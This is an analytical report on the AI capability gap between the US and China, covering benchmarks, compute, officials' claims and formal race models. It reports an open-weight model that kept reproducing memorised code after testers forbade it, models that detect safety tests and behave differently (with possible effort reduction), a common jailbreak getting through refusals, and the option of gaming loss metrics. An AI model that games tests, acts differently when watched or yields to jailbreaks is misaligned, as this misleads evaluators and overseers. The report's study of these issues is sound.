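Besides the overall index, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has separate estimates for cybersecurity and for visual reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla and Lyptus Research each measured the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Mozilla's results appear in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Lyptus looked only at offensive hacking, and ten security professionals helped with the comparison, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks, eight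 of which used non-public questions.

All the figures in the table compare open-weight models with the best closed ones.

| Source | What was tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall index | 4 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
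| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, in Head Topics, December 2026 | Overall index | 3 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Much of the variation in the gap comes from which skill is tested. Open-weight models do better on broad indexes than on hacking. Within hacking, the gap in the British tests was about four months on narrow tasks and about seven in simulated networks, according to The Decoder. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the hacking gap was shrinking.

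Tests by a single company can give a different estimate of the gap. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, on flaws in the Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview dates from April, so this test suggests a gap of about four months, while Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cybersecurity index.

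Open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping but distinct groups. Amazon's Ergo is an American open-weight model, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch estimate that Chinese models as a group have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average. That is closer to the estimates for hacking than to Raschka's three months.

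The gap also depends on the hardware available to whoever runs the model. Mozilla's 4.4-month figure applies to models that customers use over the internet, but running Kimi K3 takes a cluster of expensive chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

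The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek was furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity. It later concluded that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also trailed the leading American models.

CAISI also tested safeguards. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models. This gap cannot be expressed as a lead in months, because a developer might close it quickly by training its models to refuse more, or might match its rivals in ability and never close it. Anthropic has an interest in publicising such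 results because it competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, but the government ran the test.

### Compute as a second yardstick

Test scores describe existing models, while compute gives a better idea of what a country can build and use next. The American lead is much larger in compute than in test scores. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

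Parrack estimates that a single leading company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable models. Speed increases less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. These figures are consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5), since √3.5 is about 1.87. With an exponent of 0.3, research would be only about 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.7 it would be about 2.4 times as fast.

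The American advantage over China in using AI could be larger than 9 to 1. If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9 in total, and each spent 0.5 units on research, China would have 0.5 left for other uses and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack uses this example to argue that the United States could accept pacing, but raises the objection that China might pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

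Other compute estimates compare different things. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output of processing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's. That 25 to 1 ratio covers only one year's production by two companies, and Chinese developers also use foreign chips.

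Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculated that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured gap is only about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it says lets Chinese developers recover about six and a half months.

The compute used in one training run is a much weaker guide to capability than a country's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it calls this figure speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which was released in January 2026 and scored slightly higher. If these estimates are right, Moonshot matched Grok 4 with less than a fiftieth of the compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ calculations,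 according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosures. Companies still need a great deal of compute for the experiments that make such efficient training possible.

### What distorts the scores

Developers know which public benchmarks people will look at, and they can tune their models to do well on them. This is probably one reason *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests may also happen to cover skills in which open models are weaker, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

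A developer can also choose the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes the results on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, which had no model of its own to promote, ranked Kimi K3 behind both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, although one could conclude from Moonshot's figures alone that it was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

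A model's training data may also contain the answers to a test. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. The model had memorised much of the original code and could compare the two versions. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In other tests, the model kept reproducing memorised code after the testers had forbidden it. Irregular had seen memorised code help closed models too. Memorisation therefore makes both open-weight and closed models look better at finding flaws than they are, and it distorts the measured gap between them only to the extent that it helps one group more.

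Distillation is harder to classify as an error because the abilities it transfers are real. A Chinese model that learned to write exploits from Claude's answers can still do so, and a government worried about hacking should use its actual score. But that score is misleading evidence of what the developer could achieve by itself. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. Following closely allows distillation and has other benefits, such as buying training data more cheaply a few months later. IFP's figure for distillation relies on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published, so the estimate of 13 to 14 months is much less certain than the measured gap.

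The distortion is probably largest in programming. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to Chinese distillation campaigns. About 13 million of them came from MiniMax, which concentrated on coding by AI agents. Anthropic says that its new defences may have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences last, the measured gap could grow even if neither country's own research got better or worse.

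Differences in how testers run models can affect the results by as much as the gap itself. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours when allowed two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks models could handle was doubling every 5.7 months. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months, so someone who gave two equally capable models these different budgets would conclude that one was about ten months behind.

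Companies have published comparisons that test models in different configurations. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. Some of the three-point difference may come from that choice.

Models increasingly recognise tests, and this can change how they behave. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test, which measured whether they respected warnings, and in similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of the real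 cases. The models often misread the test's purpose. When they guessed it correctly, they succeeded 61 percent of the time, but when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded 23 percent of the time.

Hsu and Arnesen studied behaviour, so their results apply most directly to comparisons of safeguards, such as CAISI's. Capability scores could also be affected if models reduce their effort or look for a trick when they infer that they may be in a test. A fixed correction would not work, because the effect depends on what each model infers the tester wants.

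Finally, all the estimates in the table leave out unreleased models. In early December 2026, Anthropic's best public model was still Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. But the company had an internal model that scored 181.8 in September and another that scored 186.3 in November. Outsiders who judged Anthropic by its public models were therefore more than two months out of date. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven to account for unreleased models, since Chinese companies seem to release their models sooner.

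### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one-half every time, its perplexity is 2. If the probability is always one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. For a text of *N* tokens, in which the model gives the correct token number *i* a probability of *pᵢ*, the formula is:

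perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or loss. They can measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and actions.

Pachocki wanted companies to base shared limits on perplexity, and he published OpenAI's figures, measured on internal code it had kept out of training. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Unlike most benchmarks, perplexity has no maximum score that strong models soon reach, and it can give early warning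 about an unfinished model.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The most important is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures below for OpenAI's models, which 机器之心 took from Kaplan's post, show how much a model can learn that way.

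| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 is the strongest of the four models by loss, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the capability index. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

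Kaplan also thinks the measure is too easy to game. A company facing a limit would want its model to look weaker, and it could raise the loss by changing some details at the end of pretraining without harming the final product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. To score worse on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors.

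Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 to 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The best-behaved of the four, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to detect a possible test, which may be why it behaved well.

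Perplexity is hard to use as a measure of the gap between companies because their figures are not directly comparable. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own text and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Anthropic's figure of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 therefore does not show that it is far ahead of OpenAI, whose figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models also divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief has raised the comparability problem too, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

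A fair comparison of companies' losses would need a common text that no company had trained on, a unit such as loss per character, and an outsider to run the test. Even then, a company whose training data resembled the test would have an advantage. The result would also be hard to convert into months of general capability. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before, without a similar acceleration in its ECI scores.

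Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models and with measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators could run such tests on unreleased models. This would probably improve estimates of the gap between American companies more than those of the gap with China, because no Chinese company has agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

### How much error to allow for

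Suppose an adviser tells a government that China is four months behind, based on Epoch's May 2026 estimate. That estimate was for open-weight models, and its statistical error alone gives a range of about three and a half to five and a half months. Other tests of public models widen the range to between three and ten months. For the best models in existence, including unreleased ones, the government should add at least two months, making the range roughly five to twelve. The best available estimate of how far behind China would be without American models and methods to copy is 13 or 14 months, with a wider margin of error.

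These ranges are rough judgements, since no formula can combine such different kinds of error. Benchmark tuning and unreleased American models both tend to make the gap look too small. The gap could also look too large if a Chinese company is hiding a strong model, or if testers get better results from the American models they know best. On balance, if a government is told the gap is four months, the true gap is more likely to be eight months than zero.

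The estimates all show the United States ahead in both the best public models and compute, but the estimated lead in models, measured in months, varies by a factor of three. A government that would accept a safety measure with a lead of ten months but refuse it with a lead of three could not use the published figures to decide.

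## What leaders believe about the gap, and how far they are wrong

Most leaders who have put a number on the American lead in AI have given one consistent with test results. The more doubtful claims, such as that the lead is huge or that China is about to erase it, tend not to include a number. Beliefs about what China wants are harder to check than beliefs about its models, and they may matter more for an agreement.

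### The reaction to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors worried that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought.

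The White House's first estimate of the gap was accurate. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who put the American lead at three to six months. He compared R1 to o1, which had been released 130 days earlier. But Sacks also said that Chinese companies were catching up "very, very fast", which suggested that they might soon be level. Open-weight models got closer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026, but they did not overtake the best American models. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American.

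The bigger mistake was about cost. In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that matches a rival's model six months later should expect to pay half as much. Amodei thought R1 fitted this trend and that people were "way overreacting", although he considered DeepSeek's arrival as a serious competitor a real milestone. He was campaigning for export controls at the time, so he had reason to deny that China had found a way around them, but the following two years fitted his account better than the market's first reaction.

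Comparing R1 with o1 also made China look closer than it was, because o1 was no longer OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, in December, and Epoch AI dates the release of a small version, o3-mini, to 31 January, 11 days after R1.

Sacks soon offered another explanation for R1, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, R1 made DeepSeek look more capable than it was on its own.

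### Claims and measurements from the same months

In June 2025, Sacks repeated his estimate that China was three to six months behind the US in AI, and warned against too much regulation (Alper 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House then said he had meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*).

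Trump said three times in January 2026 that the United States was far ahead of China in AI. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) checked this claim against the views of executives and analysts and rated it half true. The first of these remarks came on 13 January, the day his administration allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip to China, and such sales look safer if the lead is large.

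Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who manages the relationship with China on AI, has described the US lead in several ways. In April 2026 he dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly but put the lead at only three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). About six weeks later he said that China was "trailing substantially", as IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reported. Epoch AI put open-weight models four months behind on average over that whole period, so the measurements do not explain the change in his wording.

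On 8 September Bessent said nothing else would matter if China were to "pull away from us on AI". The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He did not say that China was close to passing the United States. A week later he told Congress that the United States had a "substantial lead" in advanced chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

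Chinese officials rarely estimate the gap in public. One exception, though without a number, is Xi Jinping's call to the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), the testimony of Anthropic's head of national security to a Senate subcommittee, quotes the remark. By September 2026, China's foreign ministry was describing both countries as AI powers and crediting China's progress to its own abilities, according to Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc*.

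The last statement in the table is from Amodei's essay of 30 November, quoted at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The seven-month figure is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023. The other figures are for open-weight models unless otherwise marked in the table.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Measured gap | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
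| January 2025 | Sacks | US leads by 3 to 6 months | 4.3 months (R1 only) | Promoting American data centres |
| April 2025 | Xi | China must "face up to the gap" | 7 months (Chinese models) | Urging China to catch up |
| June 2025 | Sacks | US leads by 3 to 6 months | 7 months (Chinese models) | Opposing heavy regulation |
| September 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China is "nanoseconds" behind | 3 months | Selling chips, including to China |
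| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Chinese models are 6 months behind | 7 months (Chinese models) | Competing with Chinese developers |
| January 2026 | Trump | US leads "by a lot" | 7 months (Chinese models) | Defending looser chip controls |
| April 2026 | Bessent | US leads by 3 to 6 months | 4 months | Praising a new American model |
| May 2026 | Bessent | China is "trailing substantially" | 4 months | Defending the administration's AI policy |
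| September 2026 | Bessent | Nothing else would matter if China pulled away | 4.4 months | Defending data centres |
| September 2026 | Mao Ning, Chinese foreign ministry | Both countries are AI powers | 4.4 months | Rejecting charges of distillation |
| November 2026 | Amodei | US is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead | 3 months, or about 9 for Chinese models if one allows for unreleased American ones | Seeking pacing and tighter chip controls |

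### How the claims go wrong

Huang's "nanoseconds" was a figure of speech, but anyone who took it to mean that the gap was close to zero was wrong by at least three months. Sacks's June 2025 estimate fits the results for open-weight models and is a little low for Chinese models as a group. Amodei's "rarely more than" sets a ceiling but is easily misread as an average. It is correct as a ceiling, since Epoch AI's gap for Chinese models has varied between four and 14 months. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially when judged by whether China could advance the frontier by itself.

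None of the broad measurements puts China ahead, and none of the officials in the table said it was. The disagreement is over where the gap is heading. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A month earlier Anthropic had written that the gap in compute seemed to be widening and that tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It is too early to judge either prediction, but they partly agree, since both imply that Washington should act to protect the lead.

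American officials estimated the gap at three to six months in January 2025, June 2025 and April 2026. That estimate stayed roughly right for open-weight models, partly by luck. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so it can change a good deal in a year, and an official who relies on a familiar figure might not notice.

The size of the American lead depends partly on what is measured. Trump's "by a lot" exaggerates the lead in models but fairly describes a ninefold advantage in compute. Officials also disagree about chips alone. The White House put that lead at one to two years in June 2025, while Bessent put it at "probably many years" in November 2026. Both estimates might be defensible, because the lead is much smaller when comparing single chips than when comparing how many each side can produce. Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable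 as China's best, but that the difference in the number produced was roughly a hundredfold.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years between Chinese and American AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. On that view, a Chinese company could match American models on every benchmark and still be behind.

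The choice of metric can easily distort estimates of the gap more than the other errors do. SPAR (2026), a research project covering 447 models, found that the measured gap between the United States and China varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. Developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, but with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, so exaggeration by one side does not seem to explain the variation.

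An official who wants to sound alarmed or confident can therefore usually find a true figure to quote. As a result, many of the statements are hard to call false, but two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that the other was bluffing.

### What companies think of one another

Amodei also writes in his essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had said in October, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead". He evidently believed, or wanted others to believe, that Anthropic had been well ahead of OpenAI and Google.

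By November the visible lead was smaller. Anthropic's best public model scored three points above OpenAI's on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's best internal score had risen 4.5 points between September and November. At that rate, three points take about six weeks, which is also the minimum length of the training delay that Amodei announced. By delaying, Anthropic might therefore lose a lead about as large as the one outsiders could see, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how good its private models were.

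A company that says it gave up a lead gets credit for both the lead and the sacrifice, so such statements deserve some skepticism. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is better evidence in one respect, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, and the warning doesn't include an estimate of how close those competitors are.

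### Public statements and private beliefs

Almost all of this evidence consists of statements people chose to make in public. Neither government has released secret estimates of the AI gap like the American missile estimates of the 1950s. Bessent may have changed his public figure in 2026 to suit different audiences while his private estimate stayed the same.

*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent privately expressed alarm in May about Washington's slow progress on AI policy. This suggests his concern was sincere, but it does not show how many months ahead he thought America was.

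Anthropic says that executives at leading Chinese developers worry about falling further behind because they lack compute. This makes it less likely that Chinese companies secretly believe they are winning. But Anthropic selected the executives' remarks for a paper that argued for tighter chip controls, and the executives wanted more chips, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage.

It would help to survey officials in both countries anonymously, asking them to estimate the gap in months, and to compare their answers with test scores from the same date. No such survey of officials, experts or the public seems to have been published. Tuquero collected opinions from only a handful of experts for the fact-check of Trump. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, expected a Chinese company to match each leading American model in roughly six to 18 months. That range is wider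 than any the officials gave, and probably reflects the uncertainty better.

### Is China's government racing to superintelligence?

If Beijing is trying to be the first to build superintelligence, which usually means AI that is far better than people at almost everything, an American slowdown looks reckless. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Bessent said in September, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him but includes no evidence from him about Chinese plans.

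In the paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help to bring it about.

Some of the best support for his view comes from people who want the United States to compete harder. Chhabra told the Senate that China was "expressly focused on adoption", meaning the use of AI across the economy and the armed forces. China's AI+ Initiative prioritizes putting AI into industry, government and robots. That is sensible for a government that regards AI as a powerful general technology, but would be odd for one that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything.

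Chinese companies have also given away many of their strongest models, which a government in such a race would probably have stopped. This argument is weaker now that some of these companies have begun to keep their best models private.

Spending is harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Spending that low does not fit an all-out national effort, but export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so it may reflect a lack of chips and money more than a lack of ambition.

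The case that China is racing begins with Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, where the passage about the gap also includes his call to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra concludes that the Communist Party wants to dominate the most important technologies completely and does not want to coexist. Anthropic adds that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military sees AI as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. The Chinese military is already buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

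This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and use it for military purposes, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Xi's remark about core technologies could easily refer to chips, which China would want to make for itself in any case, and the military examples involve models that already exist. Anthropic itself warns that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good.

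Beijing might also want to lead for defensive reasons. NDTV Profit quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, as saying that China is pursuing leadership because it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao does not speak for the government. If its leaders think as he does, China and the United States are in a security dilemma, with each trying to get ahead so that the other cannot dominate. China's behaviour would then look to American officials much like a bid for dominance.

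In November Bessent said the US and Chinese governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence" to address shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Beijing seems to take the subject seriously enough to discuss it, which is consistent with either view.

Chinese commentators also make confident judgements about American aims. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's plan for pacing as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. That description had some basis, since TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's wish to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Amodei wanted that lead partly to give American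 companies room to slow down, but a Chinese reader could understand this and still object to being kept behind.

Misjudging what China wants can also lead people to misjudge what it would do. If the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down as well, because they would have less American work to learn from. This could happen even if Beijing wanted superintelligence very badly. Yet ChinaTalk describes a common assumption that China would carry on at about the same speed until it took the lead.

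If American officials became convinced that Beijing was not racing to superintelligence, they would have less reason to refuse limits on the largest training runs, but they might still refuse. Bessent told Congress in September that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have AI, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who thinks this way will want to stay ahead of China in hacking and weapons whatever Beijing believes about superintelligence.

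## How a believed lead or lag changes the care taken

An adviser to a government could cite respectable evidence that the American lead in AI is three months, or that it is ten. The difference might matter for safety because, in most formal models of technology races, a party that thinks a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions, while one that thinks it is well ahead has room to take more. The models differ on what laggards do and on whether the world would be safer if everyone knew exactly where they stood. Experiments have settled little of this so far.

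### Precautions as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

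A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value to a team of a rival's safe win depends on enmity, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, while at 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With an enmity of 1, a leader 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. A leader a full point ahead can be completely safe.

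Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities could make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 3, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 15 percent if each knows only its own, and 30 percent if both know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so a reckless winner is possible only when both teams are weak. If both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks when they are similar in capability.

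But this "curse of too much information" does not hold for all parameter values. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each also knows the other's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption in this model. In Armstrong's version the best score always wins, but research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. They consider two states, each with capability *x* and safety *s*, and call *x* − *s* a state's performance, *k*. The first state's chance of winning is:

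*P₁* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k₁* − *k₂*)))

Here *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0, both states have an equal chance of winning, however well either performs. As *m* grows, the better performer becomes almost certain to win, as in Armstrong's model. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting precautions improves a state's chance of winning more when *m* is larger.

Rivals that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut precautions to get ahead if they are close. In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues work through, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the race is safer when each state knows the other's capability, unless decisiveness is above about 6. Even above that level, openness may do little harm in this case. If the better performer always wins, the risk is about 49 percent under Armstrong's formulas, with or without openness.

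In both models, the situation is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. AI researchers may have been in that position in 2013, when nobody knew which methods would work, but companies now test their AI systems constantly, so they are hardly in that position.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, led President Eisenhower to prioritise a delayed satellite programme, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. Argentina and Brazil could probably have built nuclear weapons, but they knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were and did not race. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and the secrecy seems to have prevented a race with its rivals.

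These cases fit the model only loosely. Few of South Africa's enemies could have built a bomb even if they had known everything about its programme. And during the missile gap, the United States had a false belief about Soviet missiles, not just incomplete information, while no state in the model has false beliefs.

### What a false belief does

The same formula can show the effect of false beliefs. Let enmity be 1 and decisiveness 4. A party's expected payoff is then its safety level multiplied by its chance of winning. Cutting precautions makes a win more likely but also more dangerous, and the two effects balance when:

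*s* = 1 / (*m* × the rival's chance of winning)

If two parties are level and know it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and sets its care at 1 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.5. The risk of disaster is 50 percent. If one leads by 0.69 and both know it, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning. It sets its care at 1 / (4 × 0.3) = 0.83, and the laggard sets its care at 1 / (4 × 0.7) = 0.36. The risk is then 1 − (0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.36), or 31 percent.

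The table adds cases in which party A, party B or both are wrong about the gap. The assumption throughout is that each party thinks the other shares its view.

| Truth | Beliefs | A's safety | B's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Both correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A leads by 0.69 | Both correct | 0.83 | 0.36 | 31% |
| A leads by 0.69 | Both think they are level | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
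| A leads by 0.69 | Only A is correct; B thinks they are level | 0.83 | 0.50 | 23% |
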